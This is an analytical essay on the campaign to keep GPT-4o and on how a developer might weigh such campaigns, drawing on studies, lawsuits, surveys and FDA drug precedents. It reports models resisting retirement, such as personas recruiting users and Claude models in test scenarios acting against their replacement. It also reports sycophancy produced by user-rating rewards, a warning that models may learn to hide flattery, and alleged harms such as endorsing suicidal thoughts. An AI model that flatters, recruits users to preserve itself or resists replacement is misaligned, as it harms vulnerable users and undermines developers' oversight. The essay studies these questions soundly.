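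Any estimate of how much of a campaign is AI-written would need a comparison, because AI now writes a lot of what appears online. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, used an AI-text detector on English-language web pages. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. ThePrint's *AI content has taken over LinkedIn and X, finds Pangram report* says that Pangram, the company that made the detector, flagged one in four long social media posts as entirely AI-generated. Pangram collected the posts through its own browser extension, so they may not be typical. If a quarter of the long #keep4o posts turned out to be AI-written, that might only match the rate for long posts in general.

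Detectors make too many mistakes to settle who wrote a particular letter, but they can still give a fair estimate for a large collection. Let $p$ be the true share of AI-written posts, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $a$ the share of human posts that it wrongly flags. The share it flags altogether is $f=ps+(1-p)a$, which gives

$$p=\frac{f-a}{s-a}.$$

Figures from Bestvater and colleagues suggest that $a$, the share of human writing wrongly flagged as AI text, is roughly 1%, because their detector flagged about that share of .com pages collected in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT existed. At that rate, if the detector flagged 18.8% of a campaign's posts and catches 90% of AI text, the true share of AI-written posts would be 20%. But campaign posts are often short, and their writers may have picked up the model's phrasing. If the detector wrongly flags 10%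 of such people's own writing, the same 18.8% implies a true share of only 11%. A researcher would have to measure the detector's errors on posts that similar people wrote under observation before trusting any estimate.

OpenAI may be better able to tell how much of a campaign its models wrote, because it can sometimes trace text to them. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) describes an investigation of an X account whose viral post seemed to expose a Russian troll. The company concluded that its models could not have produced that post but had generated earlier ones from the same account. It could perhaps check campaign messages in the same way, but that might mean searching its critics' private conversations, and OpenAI is a party to the dispute. An outside auditor who published only the totals would be more acceptable.

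Knowing that AI wrote a message doesn't reveal who wanted it written. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, found at least 686 X accounts that used language models to write replies about American elections while posing as conservatives. The obvious explanation is that someone used a model to pursue a political aim. Fake accounts are sometimes easier to spot by what they do together than by what they write. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, an older case study, identified 1,140 accounts on Twitter (now X) that posted machine-generated text and replied to one another. Their coordination exposed them, while programs that judged only their text failed to tell them from human accounts. Looking for coordination would work less well on #keep4o, because genuine supporters coordinate too.

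### Personas that recruited their users

The most direct evidence of urging by the model is in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, for which Adele Lopez looked through hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts by hand. In a recurring pattern that began in April 2025, users reported having "awakened" a persona, a consistent character played by the chatbot, usually GPT-4o. They started posting the persona's manifestos, and soon the persona was writing most of their comments. By the summer, some of these users were writing almost nothing themselves. Many pairs of user and persona took up a project, and campaigning for AI rights was a common one.

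Lopez thought most of these users were not the sort of people to start such projects on their own. If so, the model's contribution went well beyond polishing. But of these projects, rights advocacy worried Lopez least, because it was mostly honest and usually matched a value the user already held.

These observations can't show how common urging is, since Lopez sought out such accounts. Lopez also found few transcripts, and without them it is hard to know who suggested what. The advocacy was for AI rights in general. Lopez does write that GPT-4o "inspired" the campaign for its own return, but cites no conversations in which it asked for one. Lopez also includes political strategies for preventing the retirement of particular models in a list of what a hostile AI might try.

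One commenter on the essay thought that the users' beliefs explained most of their behaviour, since people who think a sentient being is in trouble will naturally post odd texts on its behalf if they expect this to help. The commenter compared the essay to describing Christianity as a text that spreads by infecting people, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez accepted that these users act mostly out of altruism and curiosity, but replied that the AI had also encouraged them to overestimate their own importance. Lopez also thought that an AI can be parasitic even when the user is happy to help it.

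I think both can be right about the same user, because a sincere belief can come from anywhere.

If GPT-4o told a user that being switched off would hurt, and the user believed it, the user's protest is sincere and the model caused it. The model contributed much less if the user already believed this from films or philosophy and GPT-4o only agreed.

A pseudonymous reply, *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), adds that similar language from many personas proves little, because the models learned from overlapping training data and users copied one another's prompts. It argues that in most cases user and persona together produced a story that flattered both. It recommends putting neutral questions to models from before the craze began. A similar test for retirement could check whether a model calls its replacement a death before the user does. OpenAI has also put the idea to GPT-4o,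 which, Wu notes, it asked to write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration.

In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas distinguishes what a persona intends from what makes it spread. On this account, a pattern of ideas and text spreads, and the persona is more like a symptom of it. A persona can be sincerely kind even if the pattern behind it spreads by getting people to post. Douglas expects patterns that depend on long private relationships to do less harm, because those relationships continue only if the user stays well enough to keep talking, whereas patterns that spread through public posts can do more harm because they depend only on the user posting. If that is right, a developer who judges a model's effect on its users from the campaigners may overestimate the harm to other users.

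Douglas lists weaknesses in the analogy with parasites. Ideas mix more freely than genes, models can reason about what works, and companies keep replacing the models that carry the patterns. Douglas also proposed a test. If the theory is right, distinct strains that spread in different ways should have appeared by late 2026, and if the personas still all looked alike, that would count against it. It is now late 2026, but checking the prediction would require another survey like Lopez's.

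### Clues from the timing

OpenAI removed GPT-4o without notice in August 2025, so few users can have discussed the removal with it beforehand. One person in Lai's sample wished for "a chance to say goodbye". GPT-4o may have encouraged some users to care about AI rights in general, but it had little opportunity to organise a protest against that decision.

In 2026 users had 15 days to talk to GPT-4o about its retirement before it was removed on 13 February. Wu found that posting peaked around that date and stayed high for some time afterwards, when most ChatGPT users could no longer reach the model. If OpenAI had instructed GPT-4o to present the change positively, as the campaigners allege, the protest peaked just after the model had been reassuring users.

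This timing fits users' attachment to GPT-4o better than it fits the model urging them to campaign. It doesn't rule out urging, because GPT-4o could have influenced people months earlier and some could still reach it through the API.

Developers' tests give some reason to take seriously the possibility that a model urges users to campaign for it. In Anthropic's fictional scenarios, some Claude models acted to prevent their own replacement. These results don't show how often a model would recruit a user in an ordinary conversation, and they are weak evidence about GPT-4o, which another company trained.

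### Would urging work?

A model that urged its users to protest might be quite good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. On British policy questions, AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

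The AI's advantage on policy questions seems to have come mostly from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters they had coached. GPT-4o's defenders mostly describe warmth and understanding, so something other than the amount of information probably won them over.

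The effects also faded. Among people surveyed again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new giving decision. The fading is less reassuring for someone who talks to a chatbot every day, because the chatbot can repeat the argument.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment on repeated persuasion that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point,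 while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

A model that slipped remarks about its retirement into chats about recipes would therefore probably change few minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. But GPT-4o's admirers ask it about its retirement by choice, so the 21-point result may be more relevant to them.

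Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Arguing for a theory made people believe it more but had little effect on the mock social media posts they wrote afterwards. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), about 150 people in each of three groups decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Discussing the decision with ChatGPT or another person made no difference to how much they gave. This result differs from that of the Save the Children experiment, most likely because the AI there was told to raise money. As far as anyone knows, GPT-4o was not told to save itself.

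In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies hasn't appeared in the real world. The GPT-4o campaign isn't much of an exception if its supporters already loved the model and needed no persuading.

None of these experiments tested a model arguing for its own survival, and participants had no long history with the chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective, so their results could understate the influence of a chatbot that someone has confided in for two years.

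### When 10,000 messages count as 99

A developer who can't tell what caused a campaign can still allow for the fact that its messages aren't independent. Treat each message as an imperfect report on one question, such as how much worse the new model is at editing long documents. Let the errors in these reports have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $r$ be the correlation between the errors in any two of them. The average of $n$ reports then has variance

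$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2+n(n-1)r\sigma^2\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right].$$

The average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent reports would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of messages:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

With 10,000 messages and a correlation of only 0.01, this is $10{,}000/100.99$, or about 99.

| Correlation | Effective number of 1,000 messages | Effective number of 10,000 messages |
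|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 |

If the correlation between messages is 0.01, another 9,000 messages add as much information as eight independent ones, and no number of messages can provide more information than 100 independent ones.

Human organisers also make messages correlated. The founder of the November 2026 voice petition told supporters which subjects to write about and which to avoid, and a trade union's template letter makes messages even more alike. The formula discounts the volume of messages in all these cases, but it does not show why they are similar. A developer that applied it only to campaigns it suspected of using AI would give the trade union's letters more weight for no good reason.

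If 10,000 people send the same letter, the repetition doesn't make its claims about the new model much more likely to be true. But if each of them is about to lose a tool they rely on, there are still 10,000 losses.

Nobody has measured $r$ for a real campaign, and 0.01 is only an example. Staff could estimate it roughly by taking claims they can test, such as whether the new model forgets the start of a long document, and checking whether the messages that are wrong tend to be wrong in the same way.

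### An experiment that could separate the causes

The best way to separate the effects of polishing, attachment and urging would be to vary each independently. An outside research group, working with a developer, could recruit adults who have never used a particular model and who agree that it may change or disappear. For three months, half would use a warm version and half a plain one. Within each half, some participants' version would talk freely about its own retirement, while the others' would give only the date and the practical facts. Researchers would also let a random half of all participants use the model to draft messages to the developer.

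The developer would then announce the model's retirement. Everyone would get the same feedback form and petition, and the option to give up some of their payment for another month of access. This option is a useful check because a chatbot can make a user's letter more eloquent, but the user would still have to give up the same amount of money.

Suppose these were the shares of people who protested:

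| | Gives only facts about its retirement | Talks freely about its retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain manner | 2% | 3% |
| Warm manner | 5% | 9% |

Warmth alone adds 3 percentage points and free talk alone adds 1, but together they add 7. The remaining 3 points appear only when the model has both features, so there is no single correct way to divide the protest between attachment and urging. The developer would still learn that restricting this model to facts about its retirement would cut protest from 9% to 5%, while removing its warmth would cut it to 3%. If help with drafting produced better letters but no more protesters, it affected only the quality of the protest.

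A model can talk freely about retirement without urging users to protest, so researchers would have to read the conversations, with permission, and record who first suggested a protest. They would also need about 3,800 people for each cell of the table, or more than 15,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 3% at the 5% significance level.

Three months can't reproduce an attachment that took two years to form, and it would be unkind to encourage a deeper one just to break it. A developer that is retiring a model anyway could study existing attachments instead. With users' consent, it could randomly assign some of them to the version that gives only facts during the notice period, then compare how many in each group protest. That would test the effect of the model's urging on people who already care about it, without making anyone more attached.

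## Whether users' demands match their interests

A user can write a protest without help and still want GPT-4o back because their conversations with it gave them that desire. Knowing who wrote a message therefore isn't enough to decide how much weight a developer should give it.

A preference is shaped by its object when the object helped create it. Suppose someone first used ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet and a year later wants its company every evening. They might never have wanted that kind of company if the model hadn't provided it.

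In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described a related problem, named after the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. People with poor options can come to be content with them, so Elster thought their contentment was a bad guide to how well off they were. The chatbot user's preference changed because they had the chatbot rather than because they lacked it, but satisfying that preference may likewise do them less good than it seems to.

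### How much weight such preferences deserve

Economists usually take people's preferences as given. This is more attractive than it may sound, because the alternative here is for a company to decide what its customers should want.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide which desires should carry more weight. In a 1971 paper on free will, Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. His unwilling addict craves a drug but wishes the craving would go away. On this view, a developer should give less weight to the demands of a user who wishes they could stop talking to GPT-4o, and full weight to those of a user who is glad to be attached to it. But a model that flatters users may also lead them to be glad of their attachment.

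In a 1991 paper on autonomy, John Christman argued that a preference is a person's own if they would not have resisted the process that produced it had they been paying attention. A developer could come close to testing this by showing users how it trained the model to be warm and then asking whether they still want the model. Serene Khader, who writes about women living in poverty and under oppression, puts more weight on whether a preference is bad for the person. She is suspicious of preferences that conflict with basic flourishing, formed in bad conditions and would probably change in better ones. Her criteria would cover a lonely user who has given up on seeing friends, but someone has to judge what flourishing requires, and it is not obvious that an AI company should.

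A defender of the users can reply that most attachments arise this way. People come to love a spouse by spending time with them, and parents love the children they happen to have. Few people would care about cricket if they had never watched it. If we dismissed preferences because their objects had shaped them, we would have to ignore most of what people care about.

This reply succeeds against anyone who would dismiss GPT-4o's defenders merely because the model changed them, but it doesn't make every way of changing people equally acceptable. Unlike a husband who flatters his wife, the model was adjusted using the reactions of millions of users and sold by subscription. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that companion apps exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into something to sell, though they acknowledge research in which such apps relieved loneliness. The origin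 of an attachment gives a developer a reason to check whether the model is good for the person, but doesn't establish whether it is.

### The update that users liked

An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o more flattering, partly because OpenAI trained it on user feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that after a model's initial training, the company has it write responses to prompts, scores them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. These signals include whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

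OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a share $\lambda$ of the total reward, training favours flattery when

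$$0.6(1-\lambda)+0.9\lambda>0.8(1-\lambda)+0.5\lambda,$$

which is true whenever $\lambda$ is more than a third. Raising the share from 0.3 to 0.4 would be enough to reverse what the model learns, even if users rated the replies exactly as before.

OpenAI's checks before launch mostly missed the problem. The model generally did well on automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease and launched the update. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

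The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users "flooded social media" with examples of its gushing. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI says it was monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, so outsiders can't tell how much the public mockery contributed. But the company had overruled its own testers before the launch and reversed itself within days of the complaints, which suggests that the complaints mattered.

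Within the same week, users' approval misled OpenAI and their complaints helped to correct it. Some of the same people may have contributed to both. Goldman admits that the model's praise for her ideas felt good until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. A thumbs-up records the initial pleasure but not the later doubt, which comes more easily after seeing screenshots of ChatGPT praising other people's ideas too. In Frankfurt's terms, she enjoyed the flattery but didn't want to be someone who relied on it.

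A company that looked only at its planned measurements would have kept the ChatGPT update, so even a developer insulated from public pressure needs staff who investigate complaints. One good screenshot would have been enough evidence, since anyone could check it by asking ChatGPT about a bad idea.

Public complaints probably work less well against subtler flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Goldman, warned that training a model against sycophancy might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Users would then have few obvious examples to screenshot and post, and many would keep pressing thumbs-up.

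After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. That might help, but the volunteers are probably fonder of chatbots than most users are.

### Winning through the successor

The campaign to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT failed, but OpenAI says GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were "directly shaped" by feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users". A small group of paying customers may therefore have influenced how ChatGPT talks to hundreds of millions of people who never took part in the dispute. Outsiders can see whether a company retired a model on the date it set, but they would find it much harder to see whether it had made the next model a little more agreeable to please users who liked the old one.

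The new settings for warmth and tone mainly affect the people who choose them, so they are a fairly safe way to respond to a campaign. Changing the default personality is riskier, because it also affects lonely or unwell users who have never opened the settings menu.

Users' preferences are shaped by the old model, which makes it harder to judge whether their demands match their interests. People who used GPT-4o for a year will compare its successor with it, and may rate the new model lower for being less effusive. Training on those ratings would make the new model more like GPT-4o, even if nobody at the company decided to preserve GPT-4o's manner. As a precaution, the company could analyse new users' ratings separately. If only long-standing users dislike the new model's tone, it may be because the tone is unfamiliar.

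The campaign's influence on GPT-5.1 is hard to assess from outside. *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, a commentary, finds that the model flatters users ("glazes") and raises the concern that OpenAI is presenting these safety problems as specific to GPT-4o when they are fundamental to its whole business. If that is right, retiring GPT-4o removed one source of the problem but left in place the incentive that created it.

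### The lawsuits

The most serious evidence that keeping GPT-4o could do harm comes from people suing OpenAI. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, among other harms. *Case Update*, from the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that has brought many of these cases, attributes the alleged harms to GPT-4o.

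The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion's summary of eight cases. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three were adults, so limiting a legacy offer to adults would not have excluded them.

The litigation has since grown. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight more states filed on 14 October. The eight states cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company was manipulating users and making them dependent. They share lawyers and large parts of their complaints are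 identical, so these are hardly eight independent assessments. On 27 October, parents sued over the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. She died in 2026, so that case may involve a newer model. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that families were still fighting OpenAI in the San Francisco court on 1 December.

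So far these are allegations. A trial could establish that GPT-4o contributed to a particular death, and the conversation logs would be far better evidence of what the model did than anyone's recollection. But even many verdicts would not establish how often GPT-4o harmed people, because most people who are harmed don't sue and satisfied users have no reason to. A verdict also would not establish that the victim would have been safer with a newer model.

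### A clinical comparison of the models

*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, the March 2026 paper that interprets #keep4o as grief, compared the old and new models directly. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 difficult conversations, each with ten messages, including one from a lonely retiree coming to depend on the chatbot and one from a 17-year-old disclosing self-harm. GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini each responded to every conversation five times, producing 2,100 replies in total. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six measures.

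| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could easily be due to chance, but the differences on the other two measures probably couldn't. Some gaps within individual conversations were also larger than the average gaps. Early in the self-harm conversation, GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

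If these results are right, many campaigners were wrong to think that the newer models had lost their empathy. But they weren't necessarily wrong to prefer GPT-4o, since they may have liked its style or its caution about giving advice. Someone with panic attacks might have been better off with it, though a teenager at risk of self-harm would probably have been better off with GPT-5-mini.

The paper proposes a stronger theory, that people loved GPT-4o because it was inconsistent. On this theory, its best replies were memorable, and a person in crisis might not notice when it failed them. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and nobody campaigned to save it. The paper's explanation is that few people chatted with o4-mini. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test with these data.

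The scores warrant caution. The first author founded the company that owns the AI judge, and nobody had yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians. All three models averaged close to 9 for empathy, so the scale may be too coarse to detect a difference that users can feel. The users' messages were fixed in advance and didn't change in response to what the model wrote. Ten messages are also too few to show how someone is affected by a model agreeing with them for a year. OpenAI moved most of GPT-4o's users to GPT-5.2, which the paper didn't test.

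### What GPT-4o's defenders report

The best-known evidence of harm from removing GPT-4o is *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025), a survey of 645 people recruited in December 2025 through the #keep4o hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Duchesne and Xu prepared the report for the justice departments of California and Delaware and for OpenAI. They disclose that they are members of the campaign and rely on GPT-4o themselves, and they have published their questions and code.

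Of the users with a disability or health condition, 65% called GPT-4o a significant or essential aid. Autistic users said they could communicate without "translating" themselves. Of the users with conditions who had looked for another model to meet the same needs, 95% hadn't found an adequate one. On a 1-to-10 scale of how well their lives were going, current users with conditions reported an average gain of 4.1 points once they had GPT-4o, then a loss of 4.1 after August 2025.

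That loss is puzzling because these people could still use GPT-4o when they answered. OpenAI had returned it to subscribers within days. Perhaps the rerouting that began in September harmed users as much as losing the model altogether, and 47% of current users reported losing support they needed at a critical moment. Or perhaps people gave that period low scores because they were angry about it. All respondents rated the past from memory, so the survey can't distinguish these explanations.

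Duchesne and Xu also compare GPT-4o's benefit with that of antidepressants, and #Keep4o Community repeated the claim in its case file. The comparison doesn't work. Duchesne and Xu found that people's reported reliance on GPT-4o can account for 8.4% of the variation in their reported improvement, whereas the antidepressant figure comes from trials that compared the drugs with placebos. Someone who believes that GPT-4o changed their life will probably report both heavy reliance and great improvement, so the two answers would be correlated even if the model had no effect.

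In February 2026 the researchers sent a follow-up survey to respondents who used GPT-4o as an aid for a condition, and 110 replied. Three quarters said their relationships with other people had improved while they had stable access to GPT-4o, and one person said theirs had got worse. If accurate, these answers are evidence against the fear that the model isolates people, at least for this group. All 80 who answered a question about trying GPT-5.2 as a replacement said it didn't meet their needs. Of those surveyed, 86% rejected OpenAI's claim that feedback had shaped the new models and that the improvements were in place. OpenAI may have changed its models for everyone in response to these users without giving them what they wanted.

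The survey shows that some disabled people found GPT-4o very useful and expected to suffer without it. It can't show what share of users were like them, because it recruited people through a campaign to keep the model. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports on a user with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. He would have been unlikely to answer a survey posted under #keep4o, and the people who did answer it were unlikely to sue. Even if both sources are accurate, a developer can't tell from them which experience was more common.

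### Losing a companion

The main survey closed two months before GPT-4o left ChatGPT, and the follow-up closed a week before, so neither could show how people fared afterwards. A study published in 2024 by the researcher Jaime Banks provides some evidence from people who did lose a chatbot for good. In the days around the closure of Soulmate, a companion app, 58 of its users answered open-ended questions. Most described the loss as a death, literally or metaphorically. A few were merely disappointed and others deeply distraught, according to Syracuse University iSchool, where Banks works. Most coped by saving their companion's persona to recreate it on another platform. Many had planned for the closure with their companion, so a chatbot may be able to help people through its own retirement.

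This study shows that the grief is real for some people, whatever one thinks of grieving for an AI companion. It can't show how long the grief lasted or how common it was among Soulmate's other users. It also doesn't show that closing the app was bad overall for the people who grieved, since people also grieve when they leave bad relationships.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that ending a relationship with a chatbot isn't inherently harmful and is sometimes essential, but becomes traumatic when a company cuts people off without helping them through it. The idea is sensible and would let a developer take users' distress seriously without keeping the model. The paper's examples include Soulmate and the companion app Replika, whose users called their companions "lobotomized" after the app removed erotic role-play in 2023. These examples show that a badly handled ending can hurt people,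 but not how much better a well-handled one would be.

### A trial of gradual withdrawal

A developer that is retiring a model anyway could find out. It could invite a random sample of the model's users to take part in a trial and divide those who agree into three groups:

- The abrupt group has full access for eight weeks and then loses the model in a day.
- The gradual group has the same last day, but its access shrinks to alternate days and then to weekends.
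- The third group keeps the model for another six months.

Everyone would get the same notice and the same help moving to a new model. Researchers would measure mood, sleep and contact with friends before the trial, a month after the last day and at six months.

Comparing the first two groups would show whether tapering helps. Comparing them with the third would address the harder question of whether these users are better off with the model or without it. About 390 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a small average difference in wellbeing (a fifth of a standard deviation). Studying rare disasters would take a far bigger trial, with about 4,700 people per group needed to detect a fall in the rate of serious crises from 1% to 0.5%. The developer would also have to exclude people already in crisis, who may be the ones it most needs to know about. It shouldn't offer the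 extra six months if it is retiring the model as dangerous.

The researchers could also ask people after six months whether they still want the model back, but the answers would be hard to interpret. If most no longer want it, they may have recovered from an attachment that was bad for them, or, like Elster's fox, they may have stopped wanting it because they can't have it. The measurements of mood, sleep and friendship would be a better guide to which had happened.

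## Who should decide, and on which questions

A trial of gradual withdrawal would take about eight months, but a developer often has to act sooner and on weaker evidence. Someone then has to judge how likely the harm is, how much users would lose, and what to do about both. Today the developer's managers make all these judgements. The alternatives are a separate safety body inside the company, an independent panel, a regulator, an assembly of randomly chosen members of the public, and a vote of the model's users.

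| Decision-maker | What it knows best | What biases it | How a model or an organised minority could sway it | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Costs, usage and plans for the next model | Revenue | Cancellations and bad press | Investors |
| Internal safety body | Test results and conversation logs | Loyalty to its employer; fear of blame for a visible disaster | Pressure on the managers who control its budget | Management or the board |
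| Independent panel | Its members' own fields, plus whatever the company discloses | Members' ties to the industry or to campaigns | Moving testimony at hearings | Whoever appoints it |
| Regulator | Incident reports from many companies | Fear of blame; closeness to the firms it oversees | Letters, hearings and pressure from legislators | Legislature and courts |
| Random assembly | What ordinary people value | The choice of briefing papers and experts | Members may ask a chatbot about the dispute | Nobody, once it has gone home |
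| Users by vote | How the model affects their own lives | Fondness for what they already use | The model talks to the voters every day | Nobody |

A model could influence several of these groups without a campaign. An assembly member who wants to understand the dispute may well ask a chatbot, perhaps the one in dispute, and a panel member might use it to summarise the evidence. It would be easy to stop nine panel members from doing this for a month, but not half a million voters.

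The safety body has the best evidence about harm, but it depends on the company. OpenAI overruled its own testers when it launched the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, so a safety body needs the power to block decisions as well as comment on them.

### Two drugs that patients fought for

Drug regulators have dealt with devoted users for much longer than AI companies have. In February 2000, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Lotronex, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome. By 10 November, the agency had received reports of 70 cases of serious bowel complications, some fatal, and the drug's maker, Glaxo Wellcome, withdrew it that month. Many people wrote to the FDA about how badly some patients needed the drug. Janet Woodcock, head of the agency's drug centre, replied in *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* (2000) that the FDA had offered to let the company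 keep selling Lotronex under close monitoring, but the company had preferred to withdraw it.

Lotronex returned to the market in June 2002. According to BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002), this was the first time the FDA had allowed a product back after a safety withdrawal. An FDA official told reporters that there had been "a lot of pressure not to do it" but that strong demand from patients had led to the decision.

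Patients got the FDA to reconsider, but they didn't set the terms. Its expert advisers recommended restricted access, and the FDA (2002) limited the drug to women with severe symptoms, mainly diarrhoea, that conventional treatment had not relieved. Fewer than 5% of cases of the syndrome are severe. Doctors who prescribed it had to enrol in a programme and agree to report serious harm.

Later evidence mostly supported the patients. *Randomised clinical trial*, a placebo-controlled study of women with severe symptoms, found that the drug improved their quality of life. According to *A Review of Pharmacologic and Non-Pharmacologic Therapies*, the US dropped the enrolment requirement in 2023 because studies had found the drug safer than it first seemed. The restrictions may therefore have kept the drug from some people it would have helped.

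Avastin's defenders failed to save its approval for breast cancer that had spread. The FDA had granted that approval in 2008 on condition that further trials confirmed the drug's benefit, according to *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits* (Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015). In the original trial, the drug delayed the cancer's progress by a median of 5.5 months but did not clearly lengthen lives. Two later trials found shorter delays and again no clear gain in survival, and every trial found more serious side effects. In July 2010, the agency's advisers voted 12 to 1 to remove the approval.

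The FDA held a two-day hearing in June 2011. It received about 450 public submissions, most of which asked it to keep the drug's approval, and 35 people spoke. Some were survivors who called themselves "super-responders". One woman from a survivors' group reminded the committee about other patients, including one who had had a brain haemorrhage, and said "those people don't come to testify". The committee voted 6 to 0 against the drug, and the FDA revoked the approval in November.

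The survivors could have been truthful even if Avastin saved nobody. About 17,000 American women were taking it for breast cancer when the FDA began the withdrawal. If one in ten would have lived unusually long without it, 1,700 women could have testified that they took Avastin and outlived their prognosis, far more than the 35 needed for a hearing. Similarly, a developer could hear from thousands of people who got better while using a model that had helped none of them.

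The FDA brought Lotronex back for a limited group of patients but refused to keep Avastin's breast cancer approval because the evidence about who benefited was different. Doctors could identify the people who needed Lotronex, those with severe symptoms and no good alternative. Pink Sheet's *Avastin Loses Its Breast Cancer Claim* reports that FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg rejected restricted access to Avastin because its maker, Genentech, hadn't identified a group of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. People campaigning to keep an AI model would likewise do better to show who needs it and why than to collect more signatures.

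After the FDA withdrew its approval of Avastin for breast cancer, the drug stayed on the market for other cancers, and doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer. Medicare, the public insurer, said it would keep paying, although a large private insurer in California later stopped. The FDA left patients and doctors some room to disagree with its decision, much as a developer leaves users some room when it removes a model from the menu but keeps it available elsewhere.

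### Whether a regulator can stay firm

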